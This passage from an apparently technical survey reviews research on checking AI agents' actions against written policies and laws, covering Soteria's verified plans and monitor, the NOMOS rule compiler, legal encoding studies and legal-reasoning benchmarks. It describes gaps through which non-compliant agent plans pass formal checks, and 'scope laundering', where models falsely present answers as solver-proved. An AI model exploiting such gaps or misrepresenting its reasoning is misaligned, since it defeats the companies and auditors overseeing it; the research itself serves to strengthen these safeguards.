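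They also added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success, violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44%, 13 | 32%, 27 |
| With verification | 46%, 10 | 32%, 24 |
| With sub-plans | 50%, 12 | 38%, 22 |
| With the monitor | 60%, 0 | 62%, 0 |

Verification alone changed little, and the monitor brought the largest improvement. The plan probably matters too, since AgentSpec, which has no plan, reached only 50 and 36 percent with these models. But He and colleagues did not test the monitor with an unverified plan, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the proof and how much from having a plan at all. Some of the benefit has little to do with compliance. On the retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without guardrails often gathered all the information it needed and then handed the customer to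 a human, whereas the plan specified which change to make.

With GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria raised the cost of an airline task from 3.1 cents to 12.5, because it makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, which needs only one plan per task, the cost with Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97 cents to 43.

### What the proof depends on

Soteria proves that a plan satisfies the specifications. A language model drafts these from the written policy, and people then check and complete them by hand. This process took a few hours for each benchmark and produced 98 formulas in total. The reviewers went through each policy clause by clause, but mistakes can survive such a review. In the paper's example plan, a passenger with insurance can cancel only for health or weather reasons. The corresponding formula requires only that the passenger has insurance, so Dafny would accept a plan that didn't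 check the reason.

The upgrade to business class would pass too, because the formula requires an earlier lookup showing a business-class reservation. An agent could upgrade the ticket, look it up again, confirm that no flight had been flown and cancel, all without violating the formulas on cancellations and changes. This may not count as a violation, though. The benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, and the unguarded agent received full credit, so the benchmark's designers may have meant to allow the upgrade.

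The proof also loses some detail about data. One specification requires a refund's amount to come from a lookup of the same reservation, but the proof labels all lookup results the same way. A plan could therefore look up two reservations, refund one at the other's price, and still pass.

The check also assumes that tool contracts are accurate. If `erase_profile` deletes a customer's invoices as well as the profile, but its contract lists only the profile, Dafny would approve a plan that destroys records the company must keep. Soteria tests postconditions after each call and stops if one fails, but by then the invoices are gone, and it may miss the error if the tool returns only "done". Soteria also rejects plans with loops, and Dafny may fail to find a proof for a compliant plan.

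Each customer-service benchmark uses a single company's policy, so the results are little evidence of how well these systems handle conflicts between rule systems. Suppose an encoder gives Soteria both the GDPR's duty to erase a customer's messages and a US order to preserve them, and no exemption applies. Every plan will fail, because each path either deletes the messages or ends without deleting them. Soteria would use up its attempts and continue with a partly verified plan. The monitor would block the deletion and report the missed erasure at the end. This is safer than approving the plan without warning, but the company could not tell from the failed proofs whether its duties conflict or the model has merely written eight bad plans. To distinguish the two, a checker has to determine whether any compliant plan exists, which is NP-complete even for simple processes without loops.

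## Translating written rules into code

Some errors in translating a written policy into formulas are omissions that a careful reviewer can catch, such as the health and weather condition missing from Soteria's insurance formula. Others come from choices about details that the written rule leaves open but the code must specify.

The company's policy requires checking a customer's identity before any deletion. To turn this into code, a programmer must decide whether a login an hour ago counts as an identity check, whether one check covers two deletions, and whether hiding a record from staff is a deletion at all. Reasonable people could answer each question either way, and each answer gives a different program. For statutes, only the courts can settle such questions with authority, and *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) points out that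 they do so only for provisions disputed in court. Most encodings of a law therefore can't be checked against an official version.

### Three lawyers and nine models

Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of the Australian Copyright Act in Turnip, a programming language based on defeasible deontic logic. In the first week each worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, such as copying for research or study. In the second week they spent two hours agreeing on a list of basic terms, then worked alone on three other sections. For each pair of coders, a program computed

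$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{items that both coders wrote}}{\text{average number of items per coder}}$$

first for the terms and then for the rules. Witt and colleagues repeated the comparison after tidying the code, for example by removing words like "the" and putting every term in the present tense.

| | Terms, week 1 | Terms, week 2 | Rules, week 1 | Rules, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 4.3% | 57.6% | 0% | 1.0% |
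| After tidying | 39.6% | 84.9% | 16.9% | 38.7% |

These figures mostly measure wording. "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or as two with the same effect, and the program would count the two versions as different. With three coders and different sections each week, the study also can't establish how much the meeting helped.

But some of the differences could change a verdict. Section 40(2) of the Act lists five matters that a decision-maker must consider in judging whether copying for research or study is fair. Two coders encoded this as an obligation and one did not. In the code that Witt and colleagues print, two of the three coders also leave out one of the five matters, how much of the work someone copied. The coders worked without case law, and one merged "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court had considered the two separately. The agreed list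 of terms made the encodings more alike because the coders had settled part of the interpretation in a meeting. The similarity would have risen just as much if all three had agreed on a misreading.

Comparing the decisions that two encodings produce is more useful for a gate. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models encode ten provisions of EU law, including Article 17 of the GDPR, as trees of conditions. A language model then matched conditions with the same meaning across two trees, and a solver found every combination of facts on which the trees disagreed.

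Suppose two encoders treat the GDPR's exception for legal claims differently. Let $g$ mean that a ground for erasure applies, $c$ that the data are necessary for a legal claim, and $o$ that the claim is the company's own. Encoder A applies the exception to any claim and encoder B only to the company's own, so their conditions for a duty to erase are

$$f_A = g \land \neg c \qquad f_B = g \land \neg(c \land o)$$

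The encodings disagree when exactly one of these is true, which simplifies to $g \land c \land \neg o$. This happens when somebody else needs the data for a claim. Vernie and Grabmair use a model to turn such formulas into short factual scenarios that a lawyer can decide without reading code.

Encodings with mostly the same structure still disagreed on many cases. On Article 5 of the AI Act, the models split evenly over whether the law prohibits an AI system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement. Legal commentators also disagree about this. A company that asked only one of these models would get a definite rule without learning that the interpretation is disputed. Some of the disagreements may result from incorrectly matched conditions, since nobody can reliably measure how accurate the matching was.

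### Ambiguity that counts as error

Company policies have similar gaps, partly because their authors expect staff to ask a supervisor when in doubt. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines two policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, and identifies 15 ambiguities in the airline's policy and two in the retailer's. One airline clause lets agents offer compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a reservation. The agents usually read this as requiring the customer to change or cancel first, and refused compensation otherwise, but the benchmark's expected answer is to pay. On the two tasks that depend on this clause, only one of 24 attempts counted as a success.

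The outcome of seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on an ambiguity. Across three models, the average success rate was 37 percent on these tasks and 51 percent on the others. GPT-5 had the largest gap, succeeding on 32 percent of these tasks and 65 percent of the others. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of ambiguity, because Cao looked for affected tasks among those that agents had failed.

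The benchmark's next version provides better evidence, since its maintainers revised all seven tasks but left the policy unchanged. Two of the tasks depend on whether an agent may upgrade a basic-economy ticket and then change its flights, which is similar to the upgrade before a cancellation in Soteria's example. Under the revised answers, the agent may do this in one task but not in the other. A gate with a single rule for that clause would probably contradict one of these answers. Cao recommends adding a clarifying sentence to the policy, which would settle both tasks and any later ones.

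The two ambiguities in the retailer's policy caused no failures, because its tools reject the calls on which the readings differ. For example, the policy doesn't make clear whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it, but the tool rejects any request to cancel a modified order. The programmer who wrote the tool chose one reading, though the policy itself is still ambiguous.

### Compiling a policy into a gate

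*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a written policy into rules for a gate. Each rule lists the tools it guards, a condition, and the policy sentence it came from. A prohibition blocks a call while its condition holds, and a precondition blocks a call until its condition holds.

Prohibitions and preconditions behave differently when a fact is missing. Suppose the company encodes the US court order as a prohibition on deleting the messages it covers, but nobody has recorded which messages those are. The gate then allows the deletion because the prohibition's condition isn't met. If the company instead encodes the order as a precondition, so that someone must have confirmed that the order doesn't cover a message before it can be deleted, the gate blocks the deletion. NOMOS therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation. Its gate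 takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims.

The compiler has four passes:

1. PARSE splits the policy into clauses and records where each one came from.
2. EXTRACT has a language model propose rules for each clause. The model may only write "block when" followed by a condition from a fixed list, and ordinary software then works out whether the rule is a prohibition or a precondition. In an earlier version the model wrote rules freely, and some of them blocked exactly the cases that the policy permitted. This pass runs five times because the output varies.
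3. RESOLVE tests each candidate against the definitions of the tools and two tables. One table lists the tools that can satisfy each condition, and the other lists the arguments that each condition reads. The pass repairs or rejects defective candidates, then keeps what a majority of the five runs produced.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

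A person has to prepare the list of conditions and the two tables for each kind of business. This preparation involves much of the interpretation, because the model can't represent a distinction that isn't in the list.

RESOLVE found these defects in the candidates for the airline and the retailer:

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | A rule requiring authentication guards every tool, including the two that authenticate customers | 0 | 4 |
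| The rule requires confirmation for a harmless lookup | An agent needs the customer's approval to check a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | A clause about insurance guards the tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can satisfy the condition | The airline's rules require authentication, but it has no tool for that | 5 | 0 |
| The rule guards all tools and the compiler can't narrow it | A rule on eligibility for compensation applies to everything | 11 | 2 |

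Of the 79 candidate airline rules, 29 (37 percent) were defective, as were 7 of the 53 candidate retail rules (13 percent). The compiler merged duplicates and dropped candidates with too few votes, which left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules.

Yu and colleagues switched these checks off for a second set of candidates. The compiler then produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could never work, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could never work. One of the retail rules, the authentication rule, would have stalled every conversation. Rules compiled by a stronger model also need checking. When Yu and colleagues compiled the airline policy with a frontier model, it proposed an authentication rule that would have blocked all 14 of the airline's tools.

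The checks cover one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other's tools. They also can't detect a rule that runs correctly but misstates the policy. A telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiler turned this into a ban on sending a request while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying the rule over recorded conversations of an agent without a gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that ended successfully. Replaying a rule this way takes little effort and finds wrongful blocks, but it covers only refusals, so it won't reveal a rule that allows too much.

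### What the fall in violations measures

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench with a small open-weight model, gemma-4-26B, as both compiler and agent. The table covers only calls that change data.

| | Calls made | Calls in violation | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 | 66.3% |
| Airline, with gate | 116 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 | 30.8% |
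| Retail, with gate | 582 | 40 | 6.9% |

The gate blocked 226 calls in the airline tests, and the agent made a third as many changes as before. The share of airline tasks that the agent completed without a violation still rose from 32.4 to 47.6 percent. On the retail tasks, the agent was nearly as active as before, and the share completed without a violation rose from 41.0 to 47.8 percent.

The retail gain depends on how one reads the policy's requirement that customers confirm each change. Yu and colleagues count a violation whenever an agent makes a second change on a single "yes". If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the retail gain shrinks to 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. The airline gain remains under that reading, but the violation rate without the gate drops from 66.3 to 36.8 percent, so nearly half of the unguarded airline agent's violations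 depend on how this one clause is read.

The rates also cover only violations of what Yu and colleagues call reference-encoded clauses, which are 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules they wrote by hand, separately from the compiled ones. This is much better than testing the gate against its own rules, but if a clause is missing from both sets, the gate doesn't enforce it and the violation rate doesn't count it. An audit of the retail results found that the hand-written rules mishandled two clauses, on where refunds may go and on exchanging an item for itself. Correcting those rules raised the violation rate with the gate from 3.3 to 6.9 percent, because the compiler had produced no rule for either clause. Other clauses are still missing from the reference rules, such as the ban on changing a trip's origin or destination. The compiler found candidate rules in only 6 of the airline policy's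 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12.

Even separate encodings can contain the same mistake. The airline policy includes the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", so the compiled rule blocks the flight-change tool for all basic economy tickets. But agents also use that tool to upgrade the cabin without changing the flights, which another clause allows. The hand-written rules have the same fault. When Yu and colleagues replayed both sets over the same conversations, the hand-written rules matched all 228 of the gate's airline refusals, including the wrongful ones. The error has little effect on the violation rates, since it accounts for only 10 of the 234 airline violations. But it shows that agreement between two sets of rules is weak evidence that either is right, especially when the same team produced both.

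### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The airline and retail policies are short lists of instructions to staff. Contracts are harder to translate because they depend on background knowledge that their authors saw no need to state. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this with ContractNLI, a dataset based on 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage $P$ from a contract with a statement $H$. Wang and colleagues replaced the dataset's labels, which reflect ordinary legal reading, with strictly logical ones:

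- The passage entails the statement if $P \land \neg H$ is unsatisfiable, meaning that $P$ cannot be true while $H$ is false.
- The passage contradicts the statement if $P \land H$ is unsatisfiable.
- Everything else is neutral.

The new definitions changed 109 labels, roughly a quarter, and 89 of those became neutral. In one example, a contract covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Nearly any lawyer would say that this includes what someone says aloud, but the strict label is neutral because the passage does not state that speaking is a way of disclosing information. The standard is hard to apply consistently, and two trained annotators agreed on only 81 percent of examples.

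Wang and colleagues then compared four ways of classifying an enlarged set of 610 examples. In the simple method, a model reads the annotation guidelines and answers. In the structured method, it gets the longer instructions for logical analysis but still answers directly. In the other two, the model first translates the passage and the statement into first-order logic, and then either the model reports what a solver would conclude or the solver Z3 runs on the translation. The table gives the accuracy of each method. Always choosing the most common label would score 48 percent.

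| Model | Simple | Structured | Logic, model answers | Logic, solver answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

The longer instructions alone lowered every model's accuracy. Translating into logic and letting the model answer raised accuracy for three of the five models, and was more accurate than using the real solver for all of them. But accuracy treats all errors alike. When a statement says that a contract permits an act, calling it entailed when it is neutral is the dangerous error, because a gate would then wrongly allow the act. Claude made this error on 20.3 percent of examples with the simple method, 8.9 percent when it answered from the logic,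 and 3.9 percent with the solver. The solver produced the fewest such errors for every model except GPT-OSS.

Wang and colleagues identify three ways in which logic-based methods fail. In one, which they call scope laundering, a model presents its answer as the result of formal reasoning, but running the solver on the same formulas gives "neutral". The rate of scope laundering ranged from 15.3 percent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 percent for Qwen, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6 percent when its invalid translations are excluded. Such an answer may still be correct, but if a gate's log records it as a solver's verdict, an auditor will wrongly believe that it was proved.

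The second failure is implicit constraint blindness, where the model misses a conclusion that the solver correctly draws from the formulas. It is much rarer, at 0.7 to 4.4 percent. The last failure is faulty code. After three rounds of repair, 23.6 percent of DeepSeek's programs and 28.7 percent of Llama's were still unusable, compared with none of Claude's. This partly explains the solver's low scores for those two models. Newer models will probably write better code, but that would not settle which assumptions a translation may include.

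A solver uses only the assumptions in its formulas, whereas a model adds others without listing them. Suppose the company's policy requires an identity check, the customer has logged in, and no rule defines a login as an identity check. A model will probably treat the login as sufficient and approve the deletion. A solver can't prove that the check took place, so a gate that requires proof that a call is allowed will block the deletion, perhaps unnecessarily.

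When a model writes the formulas for a solver, it can add assumptions that the written rules don't state, and the solver will treat them as part of the rules. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a contract required each party to return materials on request, and the model added permissions and continuing duties that were not in the passage.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a neutral result, then asking a lawyer whether those assumptions hold. For the customer's record, the company would ask whether a login counts as an identity check. A lawyer can answer that quickly, and the company can then add the answer to its rules. Wang and colleagues have not tested this, and its usefulness would depend on how often the solver finds assumptions that a lawyer would seriously consider.

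### Ways to check a translation

The simplest safeguard is to trace every coded rule back to the written policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) splits a policy into numbered requirements and checks that every requirement has at least one rule and every rule has a requirement. A model then describes each rule in plain English without seeing the original text, and the system compares this description with the requirement. Hiding the original is sensible because the model could otherwise repeat it. The method should catch missing clauses and reversed conditions, but it is less likely to catch an ambiguity, since the description may be as vague as the policy.

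Tests are another way to check the code. Yu and colleagues describe a system by Zwerdling and colleagues in which a model invents examples of compliance and violation, derives tests from them, and rewrites the code until it passes. But if the model misunderstands a clause, its tests can repeat the error. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore scored the finished code on 61 separate, human-written tests. For legislation, Witt and colleagues recommend building tests from decided cases, where a court has supplied the answer.

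A solver can also check whether the encoded rules contradict each other. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) does this for financial statutes and revises the encoding until the solver finds no contradiction. This is reasonable for a single statute, where a contradiction probably indicates a translation error. With several rule systems, however, the rules themselves may conflict, as when the GDPR requires a company to erase a message and a US order requires it to keep the message. Revising the encoding until that conflict disappears would misstate one of the two requirements. The same system also adds the facts of a known violation and regenerates the encoding if the solver doesn't detect the violation. That may help explain past cases, but an encoding adjusted to give the expected answer is poor evidence about new ones.

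*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote et al., 2026) uses the proof language Lean to reduce how much people have to review. A model writes a formal specification of the policy, a program that checks an agent's behaviour, and a proof that the program matches the specification. A person then only has to check the specification against the policy. On τ²-bench's telecoms tasks, an agent built on Qwen3-30B scored 83.8 percent with checkers verified in Lean, 87.7 percent with human-validated Python checkers, and 32.2 percent with no checker.

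A proof of this kind can't help if the policy is incomplete. The telecoms policy allowed agents to add up to 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, while the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. Bhat and colleagues found such gaps by studying recorded runs. Adding rules to fill them raised the agent's score from 42.1 to 71.1 percent, which suggests that much of what the benchmark required was missing from the written policy.

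A system can also translate the same sentence several times and compare the results. Two formulas $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are equivalent if no situation makes one true and the other false, so a solver only has to check that $\varphi_1 \oplus \varphi_2$ is unsatisfiable. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) uses equivalence checks to score translations for policy-compliant chatbots. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies repeated translation to requirements for medical devices and treats disagreement as a sign that the requirement is ambiguous. Finding ambiguity may be the best use of repeated translation for company policies, because the policy's owner can then rewrite the sentence before anyone encodes it. Agreement is less informative, since several translations by one model can all contain the same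 misreading.

The system in *FOL-Proof* (2026) certifies a translation if it is equivalent to at least one admissible reading of the sentence, and it can abstain when the evidence is inconclusive. It could in principle certify both the strict and the generous reading of the airline's compensation clause, so a company would still have to choose between them.

### When a rule changes

An amendment can make a correct translation wrong, and replacing the old text with the new is often not enough to fix it. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) examines the Korean rules on which companies count as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax and other benefits. From 2015, a reform replaced limits on staff and capital with limits on revenue. A transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018.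 It is printed at the foot of the decree, outside the main text, and remains there years after it expired. A program based on the main text alone would have misclassified some companies in 2016, while one that treated the expired provision as current could misclassify companies today.

Bae encoded the rules by hand and compared the program's results with 10,901 statements from the annual reports of 1,677 listed companies. Adding the transitional provision raised the program's agreement with the 2015 to 2017 reports from 83–86 percent to 89–90 percent. Using the 2025 revenue limits for all the earlier years, instead of the correct ones, changed agreement by only half a percentage point.

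It was unclear whether companies that lost the temporary protection in 2018 could claim the ordinary three-year grace period, and Bae had assumed they could not. The two readings give different results for 189 of the statements, and 130 of those match Bae's reading. This is evidence of how companies understood the law, but they could be wrong, and Bae found no court decision or official interpretation to settle the question. Still, these records could have contradicted the encoder, unlike tests that an encoder writes.

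A program can also pass tests for the wrong reason. In an early run, a language model that had not received the transitional provision applied the grace period to the protected companies instead. Its answers were correct until 2018, so a test of only the earlier years would not have revealed the error. Models may also tend to apply the newest law too early. Bae cites a study of 51,956 Chinese civil judgments in which nine language models strongly favoured the newer version of the law.

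Suppose the country where the company is based shortens the retention period for invoices from ten years to eight. The agent may now delete a nine-year-old invoice only if the change covers invoices issued under the old rule. A programmer who simply changes a 10 to an 8 in the code assumes that it does, perhaps without having read the law's transitional provision.

Company policies change more often than statutes, and recompiling them risks losing rules. When Yu and colleagues ran their compiler a second time on unchanged policies, it produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, down from 10 and 5 in the first run. A company that recompiles its policy after amending one clause may therefore lose a rule based on an unchanged clause. It should compare the old and new rules one by one before letting the new gate approve any actions.

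## How well language models apply legal rules

A language model that judges actions directly avoids the work of encoding the rules, but it then has to do the legal reasoning itself.

A language model that checks planned actions against legal rules needs three abilities. It may have to recall law from its training, such as the exceptions in Article 17 of the GDPR. It has to apply law it is given. It also has to notice when a rule nobody mentioned applies, because a model that correctly applies every rule it considers can still overlook a court order on a customer's record. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) explains that LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks for language models, tests these abilities separately. In some tasks the model must state the rule on an issue, in some it is given the rule and must work out the outcome, and in some it must decide whether a set of facts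 raises a legal question at all.

### Sixty-one judges and GPT-5

Language models score best at applying law that they are given. *Silicon Formalism*, by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, repeats an experiment that Klerman and Spamann ran on 61 US federal judges. In the case, a woman is severely injured in a car that her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and similar losses at \$750,000. Kansas law, as the file presents it, caps such damages at \$250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

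Klerman and Spamann varied three things, which made eight versions of the case:

- The court sits in Wyoming or in South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule, which selects the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, which selects the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both people lived.
- The accident happens in Kansas and both people live in Nebraska, or the reverse.
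- Either Parker or Rodgers is the more sympathetic person, for example a paramedic instead of a drug dealer.

Each version therefore had one designated answer. The judges had 50 minutes to read an earlier judge's findings, a memorandum from each side, and the full text of every authority the memoranda cited. GPT-5 received the same materials 25 times for each version. The table combines the versions that differ only in who is sympathetic, because sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or GPT-5.

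| Court | Accident | Shared home | Designated law | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-5 gave the designated answer in every run, and the judges did so 52 percent of the time. But the task was easier than it would be for a gate, because the file stated the legal question, narrowed the answer to two states and included an argument for each. The 200 runs also used only eight very similar files, so they are good evidence about this dispute but weaker evidence about others.

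GPT-5 seems to have relied on the supplied texts. When Posner and Saran gave it the file and asked about Kansas law, it answered that Kansas has a cap, although the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the real cap in 2019. That answer was correct for the experiment, but a gate that relied on supplied texts in the same way would give an outdated verdict if its file were outdated.

Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 percent, GPT-4o 90, o4-mini 79 and Llama 4 Maverick 75. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50. GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the shared home state, whichever court had the case, so it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. A test with only South Dakota cases would have given it a perfect score. A company that evaluates a model for its gate should include pairs of cases with the same facts but different rules.

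### Whether the judges were wrong

The judges' low score depends on which answers were designated as correct, and Posner and Saran doubt the designated answers for South Dakota. Under the authorities in the file, the court should consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. The shared home state is only "likely" to be the right choice. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there. If the standard leaves that choice to the judge, choosing Kansas was not an error.

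In Wyoming, where the rule is strict, 10 of 13 judges gave the designated answer. The two judges who refused to apply the Kansas cap there cited a public policy exception, which is also a legal argument. Some other decisions were plain mistakes. In the South Dakota cases where both parties' home state was Kansas, 17 judges chose Nebraska law. Nine of them reasoned that the parties lived in different states because Rodgers had moved after the accident, but only their homes at the time of the accident count. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong answers to those cases.

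The judges may also have disliked the cap. They applied Kansas law in 31 percent of cases, although it was the designated answer in 46 percent. Legal realists argue that judges depart from the formal law for reasons of justice or policy, and that the law may be better for it. Posner and Saran leave open whether perfect formalism makes a model a better judge or a worse one. The realist argument is weaker for a pre-action check, because nobody has authorized a company's gate to set rules aside in the interest of justice. The South Dakota cases raise a different problem. If a standard allows two answers and a model gives the same one a hundred times, the company can't tell from the output that a court might choose the other.

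The experiment can't show whether models handle rules better than standards, because the two courts differ in content as well as form. Wyoming's rule selects the law of the place of the accident, while South Dakota's standard favours the law of the shared home. A judge who preferred the law of the accident would therefore appear to follow rules and disregard standards. Separating the two effects would take another pair of courts, one with a strict rule for the shared home and one with a loose standard that favours the place of the accident.

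### Tax law with new numbers

A model can also score well on a legal test because it saw the answers in training. SARA, a 2020 dataset on US federal tax law, contains 276 claims to accept or reject and 100 tax bills to calculate. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognise SARA.

They showed each model an original SARA item among three copies in which synonyms replaced a few words, and asked which one came from the dataset. The fifth option was "none of these". Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so a preliminary round without any originals measured this tendency, and the researchers then put the originals in positions that the model tended to avoid. If $p_o$ is the share of correct choices and $p_e$ is the share expected from position alone, the contamination score is

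$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The lowest estimates were 90.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 67.1 percent for GPT-5.2 and 24.5 percent for GPT-4o. These may be somewhat too high, since a model could pick out an original just because the synonyms sound less natural.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues then changed the numbers in the statutes, in the cases or in both, and recalculated the answers. They compared two methods. In the direct method, the model reads the statute and the case, then answers. In the second, the model translates the facts of the case into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and a solver combines them with a version of the statute that people had already encoded. The table gives the average score of twelve models, from Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro.

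| Task | What changed | Direct | Translation and Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the tax | Nothing | 58% | 83% |
| | Numbers in the case | 53% | 79% |
| | Numbers in the statute | 56% | 80% |
| | Both | 50% | 80% |
| Judge a claim that needs arithmetic | Nothing | 93% | 94% |
| | Numbers in the case | 83% | 95% |
| | Numbers in the statute | 83% | 94% |
| | Both | 78% | 92% |
| Judge a claim that needs none | Nothing | 89% | 79% |
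| | Wording of the case | 88% | 79% |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues attribute the fall in the direct scores to contamination. Some results fit this explanation well. On claims that need arithmetic, GPT-5.2 fell from 96 to 70 percent when both sets of numbers changed, while GPT-4o, which recognised far fewer items, stayed at 80 percent. But memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole fall. In the sets with altered cases, the false claims differ from the correct amount by only 1 to 5 percent, which may make them harder to reject than the originals. When GPT-5 had to calculate the tax itself, its score fell only from 80 to 74 percent.

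The comparison also favours Prolog because people wrote the code for the statute, the researchers updated it whenever a number changed, and the same code produced the official answers. The models therefore had no chance to misread the law in the Prolog method. The results are good evidence that models can express facts in a fixed vocabulary and that a solver calculates more reliably than they do, but not that they can encode a statute.

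On conceptual claims, such as whether someone counts as a dependent, direct answers were about ten points better. For the customer's record, this suggests using code to calculate whether an invoice is still within its retention period, and perhaps a model to judge whether a message is necessary for a legal claim. The altered statutes contain new numbers but no new exceptions, so the experiment doesn't show how well models apply unfamiliar exceptions.

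### Encoding the statute as well

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 6,232 tasks covering US taxes, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. The model reads the rules and a case, then either answers directly or writes a complete Prolog program for both, without any ready-made code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 35 hard tax calculations and 80 hard baggage calculations. A program that doesn't run counts as wrong.

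| Model | Tax, direct | Tax, own program | Baggage, own program | Baggage, after seeing sample programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9 | 44.0 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7 | 27.6 | 2.5 | 77.9 |
| o3 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 5.7 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.1 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 22.9 |

Writing a program helped some models with the tax tasks and hurt others. When Kordjamshidi and colleagues supplied the statute already written as code, all twelve models calculated the original tax bills better with Prolog than without, so encoding the law seems to be the harder part. The sample programs for baggage fees helped a lot, probably because all the baggage cases use the same policies, so a correct sample already contains much of the interpretation.

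These scores are not typical error rates. The benchmark's designers chose the tasks for their difficulty, and the margins of error on the tax tasks are around 15 points either way. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

Part of the difficulty is finding the relevant passages in a long statute. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) puts the statute in a file and lets the model search it with ordinary command-line tools and run its own calculations. On the hard tax calculations, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 30 to 60 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36 to 54 percent. Weaker models got worse. Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34 to 11 percent, and on baggage fees every open-weight model fell almost to zero. Trials that ran longer than ten minutes counted as wrong, so slowness may explain some of this loss. The file always contained the rules needed for the answer. A company's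 agent has a harder search, because somebody first has to decide which laws, contracts and court orders belong in the file.

### Correct verdicts on incomplete grounds

A model can also reach the right verdict while overlooking a rule. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two explanations for rejecting a claim. One is that the claimant missed the deadline, although a valid waiver had excused the delay. The other accounts for the waiver and bases the rejection on the policy, which doesn't cover the loss.

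Zhao and colleagues collected 86,784 responses from six Qwen, gpt-oss and DeepSeek models on policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. They checked whether each response's written reasoning used the required rules, judged every condition, had evidence for each judgment and combined the judgments properly. On average, 40.2 percent of correct answers failed at least one of these checks. The figure ranged from 24.8 to 76.7 percent across models, and the larger model in each family did better.

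This standard is stricter than sound reasoning requires. A person can reject a claim by stating one sufficient ground, but Zhao and colleagues would count that answer as incomplete. The full list is still useful in a gate. Suppose a model blocks the deletion of the customer's record because nobody has checked the customer's identity, but overlooks the court order. The agent gets the identity check done and tries again, and the model approves the deletion.

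Having another model read the explanation may not help much. Zhao and colleagues tested how well eighteen existing evaluators could tell complete explanations from incomplete ones when the answer was correct. The best scored 57.3 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50, and a model they trained for the task scored 69.2.

### Obligation, permission and the word "must"

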